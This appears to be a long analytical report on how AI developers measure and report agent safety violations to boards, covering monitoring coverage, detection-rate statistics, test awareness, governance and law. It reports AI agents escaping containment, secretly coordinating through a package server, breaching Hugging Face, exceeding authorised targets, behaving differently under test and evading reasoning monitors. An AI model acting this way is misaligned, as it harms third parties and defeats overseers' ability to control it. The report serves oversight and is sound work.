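Coverage is the share of activity that the monitors examine, and the detection rate is the share of violations they catch within that activity. The company can estimate the total number of violations by dividing the number found by the product of coverage and the detection rate.

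Suppose that in its first year a company monitors 80% of its agents' activity and catches 60% of the violations there, or 48% of all violations. If it found 48 violations, about 100 occurred. In the second year it monitors all activity and catches 90% of violations. It now finds 72, which implies that about 80 occurred. Reported violations rose by half while total violations fell by a fifth. A director who saw only the reports would think that safety had worsened.

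Suppose a company records 100 incidents in 10,000 agent runs one year and 80 in 20,000 runs the next. The total fell by 20%, but the rate fell from 1% to 0.4%. The rate is a better guide to whether the agents and their safeguards have improved, though outsiders who might suffer an attack care about the total.

All this assumes that unmonitored activity resembles monitored activity, and the assumption carries a lot of weight. In the first year, the company found 48 incidents in the monitored part at a detection rate of 60%, so about 80 occurred there. The estimate of 100 comes from adding 20 for the unmonitored fifth. If violations were in fact three times as common in that fifth, it held 60 incidents and the total was 140. If the unmonitored work was harmless, the total was 80, and nothing improved between the two years. In general, with *r* for the ratio between the rates of violation in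 unmonitored and monitored activity,

true incidents = (found ÷ detection rate) × (1 + *r* × (1 − coverage) ÷ coverage).

The simple formula sets *r* at 1. The company can't learn the actual value from its monitors, because they don't cover the activity in question. If a company leaves low-risk work unmonitored, *r* may be well below 1. OpenAI's experience suggests that *r* can also be above 1. The July agents were working on hacking tasks without the safeguards that the company applies to its products, in a part of the business where the relevant monitors were off. The best way to estimate *r* is to monitor a random sample of the unmonitored work for a few weeks.

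Chance also makes the estimates uncertain. Even if the company knew both rates exactly, and each incident had the same independent chance of discovery, finding 48 incidents would be compatible with a true number between roughly 80 and 120. For the second year, the range is about 74 to 86. The two ranges overlap, so the fall from 100 to 80 is likely but not certain.

A company's published counts are even harder to convert into a rate. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months. Other developers may learn a lot from these reports about how models fail. But OpenAI decides which examples meet its criteria for disclosure, so the six could come from ten incidents or from thousands.

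### What a clean record rules out

Tests often find no violations. This puts an upper limit on the likely violation rate, but people tend to read it as proof of safety. Suppose agents complete 3,000 test runs without a recorded violation. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. So the company can rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but not a lower one. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation of this limit for any sample larger than about 30.

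At a company whose agents do 100,000 runs a year, a violation rate of up to one in 1,000 could mean up to 100 violations a year. To rule out a rate as high as one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 runs without a violation.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor would have caught every violation. If it catches only 50% of them, the chance of recording a violation in any run is half the chance of one occurring, so the upper bound doubles to 1 in 500. If the monitor also examined only 80% of the runs, the bound rises to 1 in 400.

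The runs are also probably not independent. In the July incident, agents in separate runs left one another messages on the package server and shared what they had learned, so one agent's discovery could make violations more likely in hundreds of other runs. Three thousand clean runs from before such a discovery are therefore weak evidence about the runs after it.

Some runs are also riskier than others. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cyber test, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. Trouble was therefore concentrated in the 22% of tasks that may have been impossible. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussion. If a company builds its clean record from short, solvable tasks, it leaves out the runs where trouble is most likely. Adding more short, solvable tasks would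 narrow the statistical bound without making the result more relevant.

The same arithmetic applies to a claim that OpenAI made when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had used lessons from the July incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. The difference is large, and the test covers the right kind of failure. But Astra's true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6% if the test had 50 cases, or 0.3% if it had 1,000.

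### Estimating the detection rate

Every calculation so far requires a detection rate, the hardest input to obtain because it depends partly on violations that nobody saw. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the system. Each method gives the company a set of violations that it knows about independently of the monitor.

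The simplest way to measure a monitor's detection rate is to plant test cases and count how many it catches. If it catches 18 of 20, the estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. Catching 180 of 200 gives the same estimate but narrows the interval to about 85% to 94%. If the company that found 48 incidents based its 60% detection rate on catching 12 of 20 planted cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and the true number of incidents anywhere from about 59 to 133.

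Stricter targets require many more test attempts. A developer that can let only 0.25% of attempts through would have to plant about 1,200 and stop all of them before it could claim, with 95% confidence, that it had met the limit. A company that expects a more capable model next spring should therefore start planting attempts well before then.

Planting more cases doesn't help if they are all alike. Suppose that 15 of 20 planted cases are direct requests to an outside server, and the monitor catches all of them. The other five use indirect routes, and the monitor catches three. The overall detection rate is 90%. If real agents mostly use indirect routes because the direct ones are blocked, the monitor's detection rate in practice is nearer 60%, an estimate based on only five cases. A company should break down the detection rate by type of case and ask people who didn't build the monitor to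 design some of the cases.

Replays are more convincing in one respect because they use real behaviour. OpenAI fed the recorded activity from July to its expanded monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one. It also can't establish what responders would have done with the alert, which was the weak point in June.

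Audits of ordinary traffic come closest to measuring the detection rate on real violations. In OpenAI's layered system, low-compute probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to another model, which reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. Later stages use more thorough automated investigators and finally a person. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

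A company can use such a sample to estimate the probes' detection rate. In an invented example, the probes flag 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and further review confirms 60 real violations. The reviewer then examines a random 5% of the other 99,000 runs and finds two violations that the probes missed. Since the sample is a twentieth of the unflagged runs, the probes probably missed about 40 violations in total, which puts their detection rate at about 60 out of 100. With only two missed violations in the sample, though, the plausible range runs from about 29% to 93%. The reviewer will also miss some violations, so the estimate is likely to be too high. One advantage over planted cases is that nobody has to think of the violations in advance.

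When a safety control has several stages, a real violation reaches someone who can act on it only if every earlier stage passes it on. If the probes pass on 95% of violations and the reviewer, the investigator and the person on duty each recognise 90% of what reaches them, the whole system catches about 69%, even though each team could truthfully report a rate of at least 90%. Some planted cases should therefore go all the way to the person on duty overnight, and the company should count them as caught only if that person stops the run.

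### What OpenAI and outside evaluators measured

OpenAI has published much about its controls since July, but it produced most of the figures itself. The main exception comes from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups that each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents inside the company running on models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

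Some "eligible" traffic may not have been examined, so actual coverage may have been lower. The range also leaves between 6% and 25% of traffic outside the system. For the company that found 48 incidents with a detection rate of 60%, coverage of 75% would imply about 107 true incidents, and coverage of 94% would imply about 85. This spread is much narrower than the one that results from basing the detection rate on 20 planted cases. If unmonitored work is no riskier than the rest, a company in this position would therefore learn more from planting further cases than from measuring coverage more precisely.

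The visiting researchers also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of recent actions from monitoring. Coverage measured on an ordinary day can therefore fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators haven't verified the fixes, that they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding it during their visit.

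The expansion makes the estimate out of date, but nobody outside the company seems to have replaced it. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. By the end of October, it said it was monitoring every such workload for models at least as capable as Astra, all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and "most" workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which could mean anything from 51% to 99% of them.

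| What was measured | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal agent traffic eligible for monitoring, up to 21 July 2026 | About 75% to 94%, for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 | METR and Redwood Research |
| Coverage after the expansion | All tool-using workloads for Astra-level models; most for models above GPT-5.5 Thinking | OpenAI |
| Replay of the July incident | Alert about 30 minutes after the escape | OpenAI |
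| A real escape during training in September | Flagged within 15 minutes; human review began three minutes later | OpenAI |
| Going beyond the authorised target in a test | 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards; 0% for Astra | OpenAI |
| Compromising infrastructure during the cyber test | Can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production set-up | OpenAI |

The September result is probably the strongest of OpenAI's own figures. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet, and the monitors caught it while the run was still under way. Nobody had planted the case, and the responders acted in time to investigate. However, this is only one success, and a company can measure timing only for the escapes it finds.

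OpenAI measured the hundredfold reduction after the incident by running the cyber test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. Based on retrospective testing, it also believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Both claims may well be true, but the company had left those safeguards out of the July evaluations to measure the models' full abilities. Even a very effective control can't prevent incidents where a company doesn't use it. A director can therefore use the reduction to judge the safety of the product, but she would need the coverage figure to judge the safety of the laboratory.

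### When a model recognises a test

A company can fairly test a firewall by having a script send a request it should block, since the firewall applies the same rules whoever sends the request. Tests of a model's behaviour are less dependable, because the model may detect that a situation is artificial and behave differently from how it would in real use.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 2%. If the next model recognises 90% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 0.4%. The company would see a fivefold improvement even though the new model still breaks the rule in 4% of real jobs. Running more tests of this kind wouldn't correct the error, because a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise.

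Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study of models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since people usually expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might try to get around a warning that it thinks is part of a puzzle, although it would obey the same warning in a customer's system.

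A company can't correct its figures by assuming that real behaviour is worse. It can compare models with more confidence, because those that scored better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in production. The results of 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra therefore suggest that Astra oversteps its limits less often, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it will do so among millions of real tasks.

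Comparisons across model generations are less reliable. OpenAI also warns that a newer model may easily recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to its predecessor, so a falling rate of violations could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Measures taken from real work are less reliable too when models can hide what they are doing. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, and The Stack reports that the British government's AI safety institute found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessors'.

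Companies can reduce the problem by building tests from real failures. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new evaluations, on the principle that a test should match the kind and length of work a model does in deployment. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in production. This is better evidence for a test than realism alone, because it links the score to the behaviour the test is supposed to predict.

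A company has to compare test results with real use again for each model. If one model breaks a rule in 2% of tests and 1% of audited real jobs, the company can't reliably estimate the next model's real rate by halving its test result, because that model may recognise more of the tests or misunderstand their purpose in a new way. The company therefore has to keep auditing random samples of real work after every release, and it won't have any of those results when it decides whether to release the model.

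## What do executives and directors see, and what can they do about it?

The quality of a release decision depends on who has seen the test results, in how much detail, and whether any of them can block the release.

### From an alert to the boardroom

As far as outsiders know, the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff received in June 2026 went no further, and the agents kept running. In most companies, a finding has to pass through several more people before it reaches a director.

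Suppose an engineer finds that 3 of 20 planted escape attempts succeeded through the package server, and she doesn't know why. Her team lead reasonably asks her to repeat the test, which takes a week. He then tells a central safety team that there is a gap on indirect routes and that a fix is under way. The safety team tells executives that containment works apart from one known issue. By the board committee's quarterly meeting, the finding may be one amber square in a table. Nobody has lied, but the directors don't know that 15% of the attempts succeeded or that the cause is unknown. The simplest protection is to attach the engineer's own figures to every later summary and to let her send them to someone outside her chain of command.

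Stopping a run should require less seniority than stopping a release. An agent that has reached the internet can do damage within minutes, so the person on call must be able to end the run without asking anyone. A mistaken stop wastes some computing time, and a more senior person can decide later whether to restart. A release can usually wait for a meeting, so executives and directors can make that decision themselves. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a November 2026 tool called Control Room, which the company describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Such a tool can shorten the time between a decision and a shutdown, but someone still has to make the decision.

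### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has published the most about its board's role in safety, partly because two state attorneys general made that role a condition of its restructuring in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that builds the models, and the Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board.

The committee had little independence when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman later left the committee. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

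Kolter has since testified in court that the committee formally requested delays twice, that its requests for more data held up models at other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its power. Even so, two formal requests for delay are better evidence than unused powers in a charter.

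It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. Public descriptions of its power concern releases, and a veto over releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began in internal tests. The committee also has the right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security", which might cover training, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained how it interprets that phrase. According to OpenAI's November account, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on risk, "may" review decisions to move a model from one stage to the next, and the board committee oversees those decisions.

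*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. So researchers' concerns can lead to a decision that costs the company money, though outsiders can't tell whether any director took part.

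The committee seems to depend heavily on management for information. Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* says Kolter may attend the for-profit company's board meetings and see what that board learns about safety decisions, but executives supply much of that information too. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support oversight by the committee, whose members are part-time directors. It also could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes before agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

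The status of the people who produce the findings is also disputed. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Employees can write to the committee directly. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni did so in October, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that how OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and that the company had no clear rules for working with outside safety groups. This is one side of a dispute, and the three had an interest in how the committee saw them. But a board that relies on staff to volunteer bad news should want to know if they are afraid, whether or not the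 dismissals were justified.

Outside researchers are a newer route. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company. Employees may hesitate to approach them. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this route is not much use to an engineer who wants to go around her managers.

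### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other developers have promised board committees under the White House Accord, but much less is known about how a finding would reach their directors.

| Developer | Bodies above or beside management | Known role | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Can delay releases and require safeguards | Whether it can stop training; what staff it has |
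| Anthropic | Board of directors; Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board approves changes to the safety policy; Trust elects some directors | Whether either would decide on a particular run or release |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board; an internal Responsibility and Safety Council | Council mainly upheld ethics principles as of 2024 | Which Alphabet directors receive safety findings |
| Meta | Meta's board | Committee promised under the Accord | Who will report to the committee and whether it can stop anything |
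| xAI | Board of SpaceX, its owner | Committee promised under the Accord | Who determines that a risk is acceptable |

The members of Anthropic's Trust have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board, which could make directors more willing to resist commercial pressure. But electing a new director takes far too long to affect an imminent release. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer were to make release decisions and share them with the board and the Trust. Staff could report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously.

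Google DeepMind is a subsidiary, so its findings have to pass through its parent company, Alphabet, to reach the directors, who also oversee a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of the votes. A committee there could tell him to stop a release, but he could replace its members. A published charter that protected them from removal over a safety decision would make Meta's promise more credible.

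### Reporting past the executives

Schuett argues for internal audit largely because non-executive directors work part time and rely on executives for information. The executives may tell them what they think the board wants to hear. The head of internal audit would tell the board how far it can trust management's figures. For example, a risk officer might report that a model failed every dangerous hacking task, and the auditor might add that the testers had given the model too little time.

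Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI in 2023, when directors dismissed Altman and most of them then lost their own seats. They reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett admits that many details aren't public and that an audit team might not have changed the outcome.

Schuett also wants auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A pause is expensive, so the people involved have strong reasons to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents. He suggests that they also serve as a contact for whistleblowers, because they are independent of management but still inside the company, which matters when the information itself is dangerous. He acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for auditors.

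Schuett concedes that auditing can cause friction, which could be considerable. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by more weeks or months. Few people know both AI and auditing, so a company would have to train its auditors in one or the other. More reports don't necessarily help directors. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue" when several teams report separately, and recommends that they share terms and combine their reports where they can.

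Schuett does not settle how to set up such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* addresses that question, and its answers affect what directors can learn.

Audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods. Audits of governance are cheap and last longer, but can miss technical problems. The paper's example is Equifax, an American credit agency that had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 breach but had left known flaws unpatched. A board that could afford only one kind of audit would probably do best to audit the systems around the model, such as monitoring and access controls, since the July incident began there.

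The paper favours employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Insiders know the systems and can handle confidential information, while outsiders make it harder for anyone to say that the company is assessing itself. This arrangement requires clear rules about who is responsible for each finding, or a serious problem could go unreported because each team thinks the other has reported it.

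Audits are hard to time because high-risk areas usually get one a year, while the paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A developer on that schedule would release about three models between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, roughly half the interval between releases. The paper therefore suggests adding automated checks that run continuously, though somebody then has to audit those checks.

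The value of an auditor's opinion depends on what the company lets her see. With only organisation charts and policies, she can judge the design of a control, but she needs interviews and incident records to learn what people actually do. To judge the model itself, she needs logs and test results, and perhaps the model's weights, which are a target for theft. The paper recommends monitored, time-limited access to the most sensitive material. If the company refuses access, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing. The board's report should include that explanation, because otherwise a director may not be able to tell a limited opinion from a thorough one.

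### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter requires signatories to say who oversees severe risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that the process is adequate. That assurance must go to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money and access, and promote a culture in which employees can raise concerns without retaliation.

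The Code lets companies choose who provides the assurance. It doesn't require an internal audit team, and it allows external assurance "as appropriate". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives employees' safety concerns a more specific route to directors. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models must let employees who work on serious safety risks anonymously report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director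 accused of wrongdoing in it.

This is an improvement for the engineer with the package server, because her finding could reach directors even if her team lead thought it trivial. But the channel covers only some employees, and if only four people knew about the test, the details in a report may identify its author. A report submitted just after one quarterly briefing could also wait almost three months for the next, which is far too long for an incident like the one in July. A company can easily improve on the minimum by sending urgent reports to the committee's chair within a day.

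*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's wider approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to check their claims. A company can be liable for breaking its published framework, so what the framework leaves out matters. Not For Private Gain complains that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 mostly covers models released externally and doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the duties it has under the older Preparedness Framework. If this reading is right, some of OpenAI's most important reporting lines are promises that SB 53 doesn't enforce.

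Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring the company's central risks. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no process requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results that never appeared in the board's minutes. Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers updated the board on operations. The state's supreme court let the case proceed. Food safety was plainly a central risk for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors' duty applied to it.

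The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning in its 2021 Boeing decision, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that management reported to the board on safety only when it chose to, and that there was no way for employees' safety complaints to reach the directors. The court allowed the main claims against the directors to proceed and accepted that the board could be at fault for failing to treat the first crash as a warning. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

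Both rulings came before any trial, so neither court found that the directors had broken their duty. Shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that a board did its job badly. A committee that meets regularly, asks for figures and follows up on warnings will usually be safe from liability even if it makes a poor decision.

The duty applies to the boards of OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic and Alphabet, because all three are Delaware corporations. It probably doesn't apply to SpaceX's board, which oversees xAI, because SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024 and the state of incorporation governs directors' duties. How far the duty covers AI safety is less certain. Delaware courts are more willing to fault a board for failing to monitor legal compliance than for misjudging a business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed federal safety rules,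 but frontier developers have few such rules to follow. SB 53 partly fills this gap, because a board that had no way to learn whether its company was violating SB 53 would look much more like Blue Bell's. The duty is also enforced only if someone sues, and private companies have fewer shareholders who might do so.

Regulators can sue the company instead. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it had missed or ignored signs of escaping agents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law. The California Attorney General's Office also accuses the company of misleading the public (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. Even unproven, these allegations give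 directors a practical reason to ask what staff knew and when.

### A report on one page

To meet these duties, a committee needs a document it can act on. The example below is for the invented developer that can let at most 0.25% of serious attempts past its safeguards. All figures in the example are invented.

| Item | Entry for this quarter |
|---|---|
| Trend | Planted misuse attempts that got through: 3 of 2,400 (0.13%), against 2 of 800 (0.25%) last quarter |
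| Uncertainty | 95% confident that the rate for attempts of this kind is below about 0.32%; last quarter's limit was about 0.8% |
| Breached thresholds | Misuse safeguard: limit of 0.25% not yet demonstrated. Monitoring of cyber tests: 71% of runs, minimum 95% |
| Overdue fixes | 4 of 31, the oldest by 64 days: package server, owned by the head of infrastructure |
| Unmeasured risks | Agents sharing discoveries between runs; jailbreaks unlike those planted |
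| Concerns from staff | 2 anonymous reports, 1 unresolved after 40 days; full text attached |
| Who checked | Internal audit repeated 200 planted attempts; it had no access to the logs of cyber tests |
| Decisions required | Delay the release for more testing? Stop unmonitored cyber tests until coverage reaches 95%? |

The first row alone would encourage most directors to approve the release, because the share of attempts that got through has halved and, at 0.13%, is well under the limit. But the second row shows that this isn't enough evidence, since three successes in 2,400 attempts are still compatible with a true rate above 0.25%. If the developer planted about 700 more attempts and stopped them all, it could claim with 95% confidence that it had met the limit. The committee should set the number of extra attempts before the tests begin, so that nobody can keep testing until the result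 looks good.

Managers should keep the row on unmeasured risks even though it has no figures, and it should name a person who will either find a way to measure each risk or explain why nobody can. The last row matters most. Management should put its recommendation and any dissent from the safety team next to each question there, so that directors who choose to release the model despite the risks do so knowingly. The minutes should record what the directors decided.

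### Do directors know enough?

One objection is that most directors couldn't tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one. OpenAI's committee has included a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of Quora alongside Kolter. A director with one of those backgrounds can see that 71% is less than 95%, but she can't easily judge whether the planted attempts resemble what a skilled attacker would do. An executive who chose easy tests could give her reassuring numbers.

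One option is to appoint directors who can judge safety tests themselves. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. The committee now has at least two members, Christiano and Kolter, who can question a test's design in detail. But few people have such experience, and many of them have worked for the companies they would oversee.

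Directors can understand much of the page without technical expertise. Any experienced director can ask why a fix is 64 days late, why the auditor couldn't see the logs, or who decided to run cyber tests without monitors. In the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the boards allegedly had no regular way of hearing about safety, and a microbiologist or an engineer on the board would have had the same problem.

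The objection is strongest when experts disagree, for instance about whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Directors then need advice from someone who doesn't work for the executive seeking approval. Two or three technical staff of its own, a budget for outside specialists and the right to question any engineer would help a committee much more than adding another famous scientist while still relying on management's briefings. The staff would cost very little compared with a training run.

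## How do serious risks stay out of senior management's sight?

Even a committee with its own technical staff can only ask about problems that someone has noticed and passed on. Directors miss serious risks in four main ways. Nobody may have defined the risk, so nobody looks for it. Managers may track a convenient measure instead of the risk itself. They may measure the right thing but leave out the part of the company where the failure occurs. Or an employee may find the problem, but people higher up may play it down or not pass it on.

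These mechanisms need different remedies. A clearer report to the board is useless if nobody collects the data, and wider monitoring won't help if the person on call decides that an alert can wait. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 involved several of these mechanisms at once.

### Nobody has defined the risk

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another on the server that supplied software packages to their tests. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI dates the first note to 12 May, when an agent asked whether any other agent could upload a file it needed. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation. But the agents didn't need to exploit any flaw to write these notes, because they used shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for fetching software, so a security tool that looks for break-ins would have had little to detect.

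OpenAI therefore had a rule but apparently no regular measure of whether agents followed it. It also lacked a clear category for breaches. The company acknowledges that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual types of safety or security incident. A risk without a category is unlikely to have an owner or a threshold, and it won't have a row in the board's report. Responders who came across the notes in June were dealing with a security alert and may have seen them as an oddity of a hacking test rather than as evidence that isolation had failed.

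Data on the risk existed before the incident. Afterwards, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of agents in one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to another agent, had risen sharply. For example, if agents sent 1,000 unauthorised messages in every month of training, and 10 contained data in the first month but 100 in the last, a chart of the total would be flat even though messages containing data had increased tenfold. A loose definition of the risk, such as one covering all unauthorised communication, could therefore have hidden the increase as effectively as having no definition.

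OpenAI is writing rules, graded by severity, for when staff must escalate a problem, and the rules will cover unauthorised coordination between runs. These rules should help with the behaviour seen in 2026, but the next new problem may be just as unfamiliar.

### A convenient measure: Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a distillation tower, and flammable liquid and vapour escaped through an old vent stack that opened straight to the air. All the dead were contractors in or around nearby temporary offices.

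In 2007, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its report on the explosion, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*. The same year, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, published its report on all five of BP's American refineries, *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*. The reports distinguish personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and similar accidents, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment.

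BP relied heavily on the rate of personal injuries. American employers usually calculate it as

recorded injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked,

where 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. The measure is convenient because companies already keep the records and can easily compare sites. It also responds quickly to effort, so managers can see their work paying off.

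Suppose a refinery's employees work 4 million hours a year and suffer 20 recorded injuries, a rate of 1 per 200,000 hours. A campaign about gloves and handrails cuts the injuries to 10, and the rate falls to 0.5. Meanwhile, neglected valves and gauges raise the yearly chance of an explosion from 1% to 5%. Managers may not notice the increased risk for years, because even at 5% a year the refinery has a 77% chance of getting through five years without an explosion.

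Something similar happened at Texas City. The CSB found that the refinery let equipment run until it failed, and that staff ticked off safety requirements they hadn't met. It concluded that the low injury rate did not accurately reflect process safety. The Baker Panel reached the same conclusion about BP's American refineries as a whole, where managers had taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

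BP's injury rate was a reasonable measure of the hazards of ordinary work, but the company was wrong to infer anything about explosions from it. An AI developer could make a similar mistake with the share of harmful requests that its chatbot refuses. That share is easy to count and improves with training, but it is almost no evidence of whether an agent under test can reach the internet. Directors can usefully ask which disasters could still happen while any given indicator keeps improving.

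### The measure stops short of the failure

The overfilled tower at Texas City also had a level indicator whose range was too small. The tower was about 170 feet tall, but the gauge covered only part of the bottom 9 feet. According to the CSB, the operators' display showed the liquid below 10 feet and falling when it had actually reached about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

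OpenAI's monitoring had a gap of this kind in July, because it did not cover the evaluations that led to the attack. Yet according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was monitoring agents' reasoning in many of its largest training runs and in a "significant majority" of internal coding work. An executive who asked whether OpenAI monitored its agents could have been told truthfully that it did, without learning that those evaluations were left out.

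Two of the resulting incidents differ in who noticed and how long the news took to reach the victim.

| | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
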